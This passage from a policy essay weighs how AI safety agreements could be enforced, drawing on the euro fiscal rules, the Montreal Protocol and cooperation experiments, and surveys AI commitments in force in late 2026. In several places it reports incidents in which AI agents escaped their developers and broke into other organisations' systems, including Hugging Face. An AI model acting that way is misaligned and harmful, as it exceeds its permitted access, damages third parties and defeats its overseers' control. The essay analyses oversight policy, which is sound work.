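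Compliance with the deficit and debt rules also made public finances look safer than they were. In 2007, just before the financial crisis, more than 80 percent of members complied, because a boom raises tax revenue without any government effort. Few had kept their spending in line with the economy's long-run growth. An AI safety rule based on recent accidents could mislead in the same way, since a year without accidents may only mean that nobody has deployed the riskiest systems yet.

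In 2011 the EU began tolerating shortfalls of up to 0.5 percent of output on two of the rules, and the average shortfall then moved towards 0.5 percent. Governments seem to have treated the margin of error as part of their allowance. The ten states could expect the same response if they allowed a margin on a compute cap.

### The vote on France and Germany

France and Germany ran deficits above 3 percent in 2002. The Council, where the members' finance ministers vote, declared the deficits excessive and set deadlines for action. In the autumn of 2003 the European Commission reported that neither country had done enough and asked the Council to give them formal notice, the last step before sanctions. The first sanction would have been a deposit without interest, which could become a fine after two years.

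On 25 November 2003 the Commission's proposals failed to get the necessary majority in the Council. Dutzler and Hable (2005), in *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact*, attribute this mainly to mutual support between governments already in trouble and those that expected to be. The Council instead suspended both procedures and asked France to cut its deficit by 0.8 percent of output rather than 1 percent, and Germany by 0.6 percent rather than 0.8. Both had until 2005, as the Commission had also proposed. The Council and the Commission nearly agreed on the budgets and disagreed mainly about sanctions.

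The Commission sued, and the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004) annulled the Council's conclusions because the Council had changed its earlier recommendations without a new proposal from the Commission. But the court also held that a failed vote was not a decision it could annul, and accepted that such a vote could halt a procedure. Members could therefore still protect one another by withholding their votes. In December 2004 the Commission concluded that both countries were on track and needed no further steps, but Germany exceeded 3 percent again in 2005.

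The Council had a reasonable argument for leniency, because the economy had weakened since it set the targets. In 2005 the EU changed the rules to take more account of recessions. If the members would have accepted that change at the start, part of the leniency corrected a badly designed rule. But they made the change only after two of the largest members had broken the rule, so it is hard to tell whether they were correcting a flaw or giving in to those members.

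### The rescue of Greece

In October 2009 a new Greek government announced that the year's deficit would be about 12.5 percent of output, more than three times the earlier official forecast. The final figure was above 15 percent. Lenders became alarmed, and in May 2010 the other euro-area governments and the International Monetary Fund agreed to lend Greece €110 billion. Two more programmes brought the total lent to nearly €290 billion.

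The rescuers had strong reasons to pay. French and German banks had lent heavily to Greece, and a default might have frightened lenders away from Portugal, Ireland, Spain and Italy. But one member, Slovakia, which was poorer than Greece, voted against contributing to the first loan, and the others went ahead without it.

In return for the help, Greece's lenders demanded deep spending cuts and higher taxes, and the Greek economy shrank by about a quarter. In 2012 private bondholders lost more than half of the face value of their bonds. A government watching this would have had little reason to borrow carelessly in the hope of similar treatment. Despite the promise never to rescue a member, the EU's court later ruled that such loans were legal if they came with strict conditions and the borrower remained responsible for its own debts.

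Kehoe and Chari warned in 2008 that a central bank might be unable to resist pressure to inflate and that a union might be unwilling to enforce its limits. The union did fail to enforce them, but inflation stayed low for most of the decade after the rescue. Help came through loans and through bonds that the central bank bought or promised to buy. The case supports the general idea that a common body may be unable to refuse help, but not the idea that it would give that help through inflation.

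It is also uncertain whether the expectation of a rescue caused the borrowing. Before the crisis, lenders charged Greece only slightly higher interest rates than Germany. They may have expected the other members to pay, or they may not have thought a euro-area government could default.

### Why the limits and the promise failed

The limits failed in 2003 largely because the members had to enforce them on themselves. A finance minister who expects to exceed the limit in a few years has a reason to vote for leniency now.

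This explains the Greek rescue less well. Germany and the Netherlands, which did not need a rescue themselves, lent because refusing looked more dangerous. An independent authority that cared about the whole euro area would probably have lent too.

A 2011 reform offers a partial test because it took some power away from the members. The Council now needs a majority to block a fine the Commission proposes, whereas before it needed a majority to impose one. In 2016 the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits, but the Commission proposed fines of zero. The Commission had no budget of its own to protect from a future fine, but fining a government with too large a deficit makes the deficit larger, and both countries had just been through a severe recession. An independent enforcer can therefore stop members from protecting each other and still be unable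 to carry out its threats.

Greece's limits also failed because the official figures were wrong, and no change in the voting rules could have fixed that. A safety floor would have the same problem if each of the ten states reported its own spending.

The EU suspended the limits during the pandemic, from 2020 to 2023, and revised rules came into force in April 2024. Under the old debt rule, a country had to remove a twentieth of its debt above 60 percent of output each year. A country with debt of 120 percent had to cut it by 3 percentage points a year. From 2025, the European Fiscal Board counts such a country as compliant if its debt falls by 1 point. The Council also sets a limit on spending growth for each country. This addresses the problem that one limit may not suit all members, but it gives them another opportunity to be lenient with each other.

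These rules would be hard to copy for AI. A deficit limit of 3 percent grows with the economy, whereas a compute cap loosens whenever algorithms improve. The Pact also allowed ten months from the start of the procedure to sanctions, which would use up most of the 12-month response window in Gan's example of an AI pause. In the German case, the Council had not even given formal notice after a year.

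### Argentina's provinces and the American states

Chari and Kehoe discuss Argentina, whose provinces share a currency but set their own budgets. The provinces regularly ran deficits that the central bank ended up financing. Because they expected this financing, they had less reason to economise. Argentina also had high and unstable inflation, as the theory predicts.

In 1991 Argentina committed by law to a fixed exchange rate between the peso and the dollar, which greatly restricted the central bank's power to print money for the provinces. Chari and Kehoe cite some evidence that provincial deficits then fell. But in 2001 several provinces that had run short of pesos paid their staff in notes of their own, which circulated as money. The peg collapsed in early 2002, and the national government later rescued the provinces again by exchanging their notes for pesos.

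Chari and Kehoe regard the United States as the successful case because its central bank is independent and so protected from pressure by the states. It also matters that Congress refused to take over the debts of eight states and the territory of Florida when they stopped paying their lenders in the early 1840s. Many states then wrote borrowing limits into their own constitutions, and nearly all now have some requirement to balance their budgets.

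According to the theory, the states should not need limits, because the centre's refusal is credible. The most likely explanation for the limits is that voters wanted to restrain their own politicians. Chari and Kehoe leave this motive out because they assume that every government already does what is best for its residents. Because the states have limits and also face a credible refusal, their record cannot show how well either would work alone.

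Congress could also refuse to help the states unusually easily in the 1840s, because much of the loss fell on British and other foreign lenders and the defaults would not ruin many Americans. Refusing help after a serious AI accident would hurt the population of the careless country and perhaps its neighbours. The US federal government also has its own taxes and courts, whereas a body shared by ten countries would depend on the members it was supposed to discipline. The American case is therefore a better guide to how one government might treat its AI companies than to how rival governments might treat one another.

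### Counting countries with limits

Von Hagen and Eichengreen found that 37 of 49 countries restrict the budgets of lower governments. This is evidence that central governments worry about the problem, and Kehoe and Chari use it that way. The count cannot show that the restrictions work, because it doesn't measure compliance. Every EU member has the same 3 percent limit, yet compliance differs enormously.

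Comparing the deficits of the 37 countries with those of the other 12 wouldn't show whether limits reduce deficits either. Suppose provinces that expect rescues run deficits of 4 percent without a limit and 3 percent with one, while provinces that expect no rescue run deficits of 1 percent. If only the countries whose provinces expect rescues adopt limits, the provinces with limits will have deficits three times as large as the rest, even though every limit has helped. The comparison can also make limits look effective when they had no effect, if cautious countries adopt limits that they would have kept to anyway.

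A count of countries with AI safety rules would have the same weakness. Better evidence would come from following the same countries before and after a change, preferably one they did not choose.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in refrigerators and spray cans. Its members enforced it partly by restricting trade with non-members in these chemicals and in products containing them.

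Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, explain why trade restrictions on outsiders can work. An outsider that loses more from the restrictions than it gains from free-riding wants to join if it is sure that others will too. The restrictions turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem.

Trade restrictions can have a large effect in the model where the ten states share the benefits of safety spending. Without them, a state that leaves the full group gains 31.5, and only groups of up to three are stable. If trade between any two states is worth 5 to each and members don't trade with outsiders, a state that leaves the full group loses trade worth 45, so it stays. With seven or more members, nobody wants to leave and outsiders want to join. With five or fewer, members want to leave and nobody wants to join, because most of the available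 trade is with outsiders. The treaty therefore has to start with enough members. Montreal required ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption in 1986.

The threat to stop trading was credible because a ban on CFC imports protected members' chemical companies from competitors that ignored the treaty and kept production from moving abroad. The United States also expected the benefits of cutting CFCs to be worth many times the cost, even if it acted alone. A few large companies made much of the world's CFCs, and they could sell substitutes instead.

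Trade restrictions alone would have been hard on poorer countries, which had done little of the damage. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members agreed on a fund to cover the extra cost of switching. The fund started with $160 million for three years, plus up to $80 million more if countries such as China and India joined, and both soon did. For 2024 to 2026, members agreed on a budget of $965 million. Richer countries contribute on a scale based on the one for UN dues, so they don't need a separate appeal for each contribution.

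Every UN member had ratified the treaty by 2009. The world has since phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals it originally covered, and scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by around 2040 over most of the world and by around 2066 over the Antarctic. Some of this would have happened without the treaty, because several countries had already begun to act.

Members of the Montreal Protocol did not always punish breaches. In 1995, Russia announced that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. Other countries paid to help close its factories on a set timetable, and production stopped in 2000. Another country with working factories might have concluded that it could get money by missing a deadline, though Russia's excuse, economic collapse, would have been hard to copy.

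Breaches also leave traces in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising since about 2012, and measurements soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell quickly after China cracked down. Exposing the breach took about six years, a tolerable delay because the ozone layer changes slowly. Secret AI development leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere, and a six-year lead could be decisive.

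Few companies can make advanced chips, as was true of CFCs, so a group containing the main suppliers could threaten outsiders with a ban. But CFC makers had a safer substitute to sell. Chip makers have none, so they would lose sales and press their governments to weaken the ban. Outsiders would also have a reason to develop their own chips, and the threat would stop working once they succeeded.

### Groups that must reach a target

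In laboratory experiments, researchers can change one condition and keep the rest the same. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group's payments reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If not, everyone could lose it, with a probability the group knew in advance.

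An equal share of the target was €20 per student. The table compares what a student could expect to keep if everyone paid that share and if nobody paid anything.

| Chance of losing everything if the target is missed | Kept if all pay €20 | Expected if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

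At a risk of 10 percent, missing the target was the better outcome for the group. The surprising result is in the first row, where half of the groups failed even though paying was clearly worthwhile. The danger persuaded people in these groups to pay, but they still narrowly missed the target, which suggests that students who had paid too little early on left the others to close the gap.

This supports the idea that governments cooperate more on AI when they believe the danger is serious. But Milinski and colleagues told every student the same probability of loss, while governments disagree about how likely an AI disaster is. The students could also see after each round what others had paid. And a late payment counted as much as an early one, whereas safety research that arrives after a dangerous system is in use may help far less.

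### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Barrett and Dannenberg tested how uncertainty affects such groups. Their 400 participants played in groups of ten, with ten groups for each of four versions of the game. Each player had €11 to spend on chips for the common good and another €20 that they could not spend. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. In the basic version, everyone lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips.

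If all ten players bought 15 chips, each spent €6 and went home with €32.50. If nobody bought any, each was left with €16. A player who dropped out of a successful group saved €6 but lost more than €15, so nobody had a reason to drop out.

In the second version, the loss was somewhere between €10 and €20. In the third, the loss was again €15 but the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200 chips. The fourth combined the two kinds of uncertainty. Players first proposed a group target and made individual pledges, none of them binding. After they had bought their chips, a computerised spinning wheel determined any uncertain amounts.

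| What players did not know | Average target proposed | Average pledge per player | Average chips bought by the group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151.9 | 14.7 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149.1 | 14.4 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166.3 | 15.8 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167.0 | 15.5 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. Players who did not know the threshold proposed and pledged more than those who did, but then bought about half as much, because an extra chip no longer decided whether the group was safe. Between 100 and 200 chips, each one only reduced the risk by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to each player. Each chip also paid every player 5 cents, so a player who bought an expensive chip paid €1 and got back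 20 cents, while the group as a whole got €2.

By the same arithmetic, the last expensive chip would be worth its price to the buyer if the uncertain range were no more than 15 chips wide. In Barrett and Dannenberg's follow-up experiment, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, cooperation was highly sensitive to whether the uncertainty was just inside or just outside such a dividing line. Still, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold.

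This is a serious problem for voluntary limits on AI, because nobody knows at what capability a system would become impossible to control. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can pace themselves partly because they know exactly where the danger begins. But they can also respond to each other over time, which Barrett and Dannenberg's players could not do after buying their chips. If governments could observe and match one another's actions, a rough agreement on where to stop might be enough.

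The ten states could also agree on a cap well below any plausible danger point. This would give inspectors a clear line to check, but the cap alone would not turn the problem into a coordination game. Each state would know that going slightly over the cap would probably do no harm, so the agreement would still need penalties.

### People who pay to punish

Economic theory predicts that selfish people will not pay to punish a free-rider whom they will never meet again. Fehr and Gächter tested this with 112 students in Zurich in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000). In each round, each member of a four-person group received 20 tokens. Every token put into a common project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so the group received 1.6 tokens but the contributor got back only 0.4.

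The students played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, some groups in one order and some in the other. When punishment was possible, members saw what each of the others had contributed and could punish them by assigning points. Each point took away a tenth of the recipient's earnings for that round. The first point cost the punisher one token, and the price per point rose, so ten points cost 30 tokens in total. Some students stayed in the same group throughout, while others joined a new random group each round.

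| Average contribution out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Changing groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Many students did pay to punish, and those who contributed least compared with their group received the most punishment points. In the groups that stayed together, 89 percent of punished students who had contributed less than the maximum raised their contribution in the next round, by 4.6 tokens on average. In the last round with punishment, 82.5 percent of these groups' members contributed everything.

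Punishment left groups worse off at first, because both the punisher and the punished lost money. Groups that stayed together were better off with punishment from the fourth round onwards, while groups whose members changed were better off only in the last two rounds. By the last round, the gain was about 20 percent for groups that stayed together and 10 percent for the others. A short AI agreement might therefore end before the gains from enforcement had covered its cost.

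The experiment weakens the argument that nobody will pay for sanctions on a state that breaks its compute cap, because some people punish even when they gain nothing by it. Fehr and Gächter's 1999 version of the paper attributes this to anger, which makes a threat credible even when carrying it out is against the punisher's self-interest. Ministers may also be angry at a state that cheats, but they have to answer to industries that would lose from the sanctions.

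The ten states would lack several conditions that helped the students. The students saw each other's exact contributions right after each round, whereas a hidden data centre might go unnoticed for months. A student could also cut a free-rider's earnings for one round without affecting anything else, but sanctions on a large state would disrupt trade for everyone. The students never learned who had punished them. Even so, some who had contributed more than average were punished, and Fehr and Gächter suggest that revenge was one reason. A government would know exactly who had imposed sanctions on it and could retaliate for years.

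## Which AI commitments can be enforced today?

The EU's AI Act is the easiest to enforce of the commitments that governments and AI companies have made so far, because a public authority can demand evidence and impose a fine. Under most of the others, the government or company that made the commitment also judges whether it has been kept.

The table gives short answers, as of early December 2026, to four questions about each commitment: who decides whether someone has broken it, what outsiders can check, what the penalty is, and who can withdraw it.

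| Commitment | Who decides? | What can outsiders check? | Penalty | Who can withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | European Commission, subject to the EU's court | Documents and, on request, the model itself | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide sales (or €15 million if higher), or a ban from the EU market | EU lawmakers |
| White House accord | Nobody | What companies show their auditors | None | Each company |
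| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators can report but not rule | Much of what employees see at Anthropic, less at OpenAI | Bad publicity | Each company |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Anthropic | Its published reports | Bad publicity | Anthropic |
| US–China understandings | Each government for itself | Almost nothing | None | Either government |
| San Francisco Declaration | Its signatories | Trade in chips and equipment | None reported | Each signatory |
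| US chip export controls | US government | Sales and, less easily, rented computing | Legal penalties for sellers | US government |

### The AI Act's powers over AI models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, under the AI Act. The providers' duties took effect in August 2025. All of them must document their models and summarise their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

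The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives misleading information, ignores a measure the Commission has requested, or denies it access to a model. It must hear the provider first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

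The maximum fine is 3 percent of the previous year's sales, which is €600 million for a company with sales of €20 billion. If skipping a safeguard saved that company €100 million and the chance of a maximum fine was 10 percent, the expected fine would be only €60 million. The maximum also lags behind sales at fast-growing companies. If sales tripled within a year, the maximum would be 1 percent of the current year's sales.

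Losing the EU market could cost a provider far more. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission can keep a model off the market, even before it opens a formal case, if the matter is urgent and the provider appears to have broken the rules. This threat is most credible before release, because banning a model that many businesses already rely on hurts them too, as in the example of the untested AI system in hospitals.

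The same regulation lets the Commission demand source code, a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The provider may have to switch off logging that would show what the inspectors did.

The Commission still has to use these powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. They complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and test results.

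By 4 December 2026 the Commission had not opened formal proceedings over the summer's incidents, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. The first formal requests for information went to AI providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Questions about the incidents followed in October, and the Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open proceedings in December or January.

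If the Commission waits until January, it will only be starting its case six months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That is half of the 12-month response window in Gan's example of a pause. The companies would then get at least 21 days to answer any preliminary findings.

The companies may also have a defence, because lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some argue it covers only models on the market, not models in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The companies may have another argument because that attack took place in July, before the Commission could fine anyone.

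Even under the official's interpretation, the Commission may be unable to act on a model in testing until an accident happens. A company that secretly develops a dangerous system could therefore avoid enforcement at the stage when hidden progress most undermines restraint.

Governments don't vote on these fines, so they can't protect a company the way the Council protected France and Germany in 2003. But the Commission can be lenient on its own, as it was when it proposed fines of zero for Spain and Portugal. Bloomberg notes that the cases could raise tensions with the United States, whose president accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American firms.

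EU lawmakers can also change the Act. In July 2026 they postponed its duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and lending, to December 2027 and August 2028. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the official reasons were that technical standards were late and governments had been slow to set up national authorities. These are fair reasons, but companies that had prepared on time gained nothing from doing so. The Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension because the new dates are fixed, but lawmakers postponed the old dates even though those were fixed too.

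### Promises to admit outside inspectors

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC article, quotes Trump praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

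The accord gives nobody the power to punish a company that ignores it. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies also keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what the public learns.

A public promise can still have legal consequences. US law forbids companies from deceiving consumers, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law, is investigating the AI industry. A company might face a case if it falsely claimed to have an independent auditor, but probably not if it openly left the accord.

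Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more than the accord calls for. On 12 September their heads, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, each pledged to let outside evaluators work inside his company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic has largely done this, while OpenAI has done only part of it.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give such access to a team from METR. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms. Six METR employees have a desk, company equipment and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They normally can't see customer data, confidential exchanges with lawyers or the design of the models.

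METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can redact only narrow categories of information that it fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far. These terms make it hard to hide a bad finding. But Anthropic treats details of its compute and training as commercially sensitive, so METR's reports may leave out what a rival would need to match Anthropic's pace. Evaluators can therefore inform the public about risk but may not give competitors the assurance that would help them slow down together.

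Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Accenture's independence is more doubtful because Anthropic pays it directly and the two run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a company from within while doing other significant business with it.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement doesn't provide the employee-level access that Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. The accord, a weak collective promise, may have made it easier for OpenAI to fall short of Altman's stronger individual one,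 though OpenAI calls this a first phase and may still extend access.

In October, before the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators learn less if staff are afraid to talk to them.

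Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why access matters. Outsiders used to test mostly the finished model, shortly before release, but the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models, which a test of the model alone can't show. Apollo sells evaluations, so it benefits from this argument, but its point about timing is sound. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even good access may achieve little if the findings don't influence the company's decisions.

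These arrangements may make it harder for the EU to find inspectors. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. METR now works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and few organisations have comparable experience.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, sets out the safeguards the company needs before it trains or releases more dangerous models. Its earlier terms were firmer and committed Anthropic to pause training if its models became too capable for the safeguards it had. Later versions of those terms let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, but Anthropic then had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

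Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, drops the general promise to pause. Anthropic now says it would delay development if it had a significant lead over its competitors and considered the risk of catastrophe serious. Without such a lead, it aims to at least match its competitors' safety efforts. It also promises to publish plans for its safety work and regular reports on its models' risks.

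The company argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It had also hoped governments would turn policies like its own into law, but they had moved slowly.

Critics replied that competition was exactly what the promise was meant for, since a company without close rivals can be careful anyway. Chris Painter of METR thought the change understandable but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever prompting alarm.

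The change looks partly like time inconsistency. The promise brought benefits early by earning trust and encouraging other developers to publish similar policies, but the burden would come only when Anthropic had to stop. Once a company has the trust, it has less reason to keep its promise. If people expect this, they will trust the next such promise less.

But Anthropic had also learned since 2023 that most governments would not soon bind its rivals. One test of the change is whether Anthropic would have accepted the new exception at the start, and the evidence is mixed. The old policy already had an exception for reckless rivals, but the new one requires only that a competitor be close behind. Anthropic also made the change when the old promise was becoming harder to keep, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it was responding to new information or to pressure.

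The new terms can't sustain a joint pause by themselves. If two equally advanced companies both adopted them, neither would have a significant lead, so neither would have to stop. A promise to pause whenever the rival verifiably pauses would do more to sustain one, at least in a stag hunt.

### What the United States and China agreed

No higher authority can hold Washington and Beijing to their promises, so those promises will last only if they are in both sides' interest. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). VOA (2026) reported that the channel was not yet operational in mid-November and that senior officials still relied on contacting one another directly. Coverage of the two leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, does not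 report that the channel had opened.

A hotline between the US and China could be useful even without penalties. If AI agents from one country accidentally broke into the other's power grid, both governments would want the victim to know it wasn't an attack. This is a coordination problem, and a hotline helps as long as each side believes the other. But a government behind a deliberate attack could also claim it was an accident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asks how the two sides will define an incident and who will answer the calls.

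After Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an agreement on military AI but described its scope in two different ways. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first says that humans should always be involved in any military decisions AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second version would allow an AI system to order a small strike by itself.

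No written statement from the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA. The leaders could have written it down, since they issued a declaration on nuclear risks with Vladimir Putin the same day. Without a text, either government can later say it understood something different. Xi said in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), but that leaves open what commanders may delegate.

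Compliance with even a precisely worded commitment would be hard to verify. Satellite photos of a missile base can't show whether an officer considered a target or simply approved a machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders could come to rely on such recommendations under wartime pressure. A rule that only requires a human to be involved would allow that reliance.

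Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI with Xi, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content or timing. Asked what minimal safeguards would mean, Trump said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. So far, the guardrails include no specific commitment that either side could break.

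### Limits on chips

The San Francisco Declaration is a written agreement that does more to protect the supply of AI technology than to make the technology safe. The United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the UK signed it on 15 November 2026. They promised to cooperate against theft and smuggling of AI technology and to protect the ports, power supplies and computer networks that the industry needs. Anews reports that they will set up working groups and that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign later.

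Neither Anews nor VOA mentions a penalty for breaking the declaration or a body that would decide whether a signatory had broken it. The agreement could still matter for safety, because if members can trace chips and stop smuggling, they are better able to check a compute cap and to keep countries that reject one from buying chips. But the declaration contains no cap, so members would have to agree on one first. It also promises a "level playing field" for innovation, which members might use to oppose a limit that affected some of them more than others.

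The day after the signing, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies could otherwise get around a limit on chip sales by renting computing power. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can still buy with a licence.

Export controls limit a rival without needing its agreement, so Washington can introduce them quickly and punish sellers under US law. But China hasn't promised anything, so it has good reason to look for ways around them. Trump acknowledged that China would make its own chips if it couldn't buy American ones. Bessent thinks China is many years behind and has ordered few H200s as part of an effort to build its own supply.

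A member that accepts a compute cap gets the other members' restraint in return, and could lose that restraint if it cheats. Export controls don't offer China this exchange, because American developers can keep expanding however little compute China uses. For the same reason, the controls do nothing about accidents caused by American systems, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

Export controls could make a later agreement easier to enforce. As in Gan's model, a follower with less compute takes longer to catch up, so keeping China's compute low would give inspectors more time to discover cheating. In the long run, however, the controls could make enforcement harder if they led China to build a separate chip industry, because inspectors would probably have more trouble counting its chips than chips American companies had sold under licence.

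The United States could also offer to relax the controls in exchange for inspections, but China would have little reason to accept if it expected the next administration to withdraw the offer. The current administration has been inconsistent too, with its commerce secretary favouring chip sales to China and Bessent taking a harder line. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures.

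Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage AI risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Washington can pursue both aims with a hotline, but much less easily with a compute cap, because China would be unlikely to accept a permanent disadvantage.

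### The dispute over a global authority

The main argument for a binding international body is that AI accidents cross borders, while most enforcement is national. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, makes a version of this argument, warning that incidents like the Hugging Face attack are often international and likely to happen again. According to Uuk, the EU is seeking a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and it says fierce competition leads companies to release powerful models without enough testing.

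The open letter on the AI Act asks the EU to support Canada's proposal for a Technology Stability Board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, where financial regulators coordinate their rules but can't force governments to adopt them. A similar body for AI could help countries agree on tests and share information about incidents, but it could not punish a state that released a dangerous system.

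The US government opposes global regulation of AI. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his preferred term for AI, and said the United States would not allow rules that destroyed the technology's potential. He called AI almost completely good but said it had some bad elements that people need to watch, VOA reports.

If AI is as beneficial as Trump believes, a mistaken global rule could do a lot of harm, and a body strong enough to resist pressure would also be slow to correct its mistakes. A compute cap would restrict the United States more than most countries, because it has so many of the leading developers. These are reasons to choose limits carefully, but they leave open who would protect people in other countries from an American system that escapes its developer's control.

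Trump's willingness to negotiate with Xi suggests that he objects more to a common authority than to limits in general. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen sees a chance to discuss global rules with them. But Congress can't join a global body by itself, because the US president negotiates treaties and two-thirds of the senators voting must approve them. Congress could try to pass a national law like the EU's AI Act, although Trump could veto it. Such a law would give American regulators power over most of the leading developers without a treaty, but not over a developer that worked only in China.
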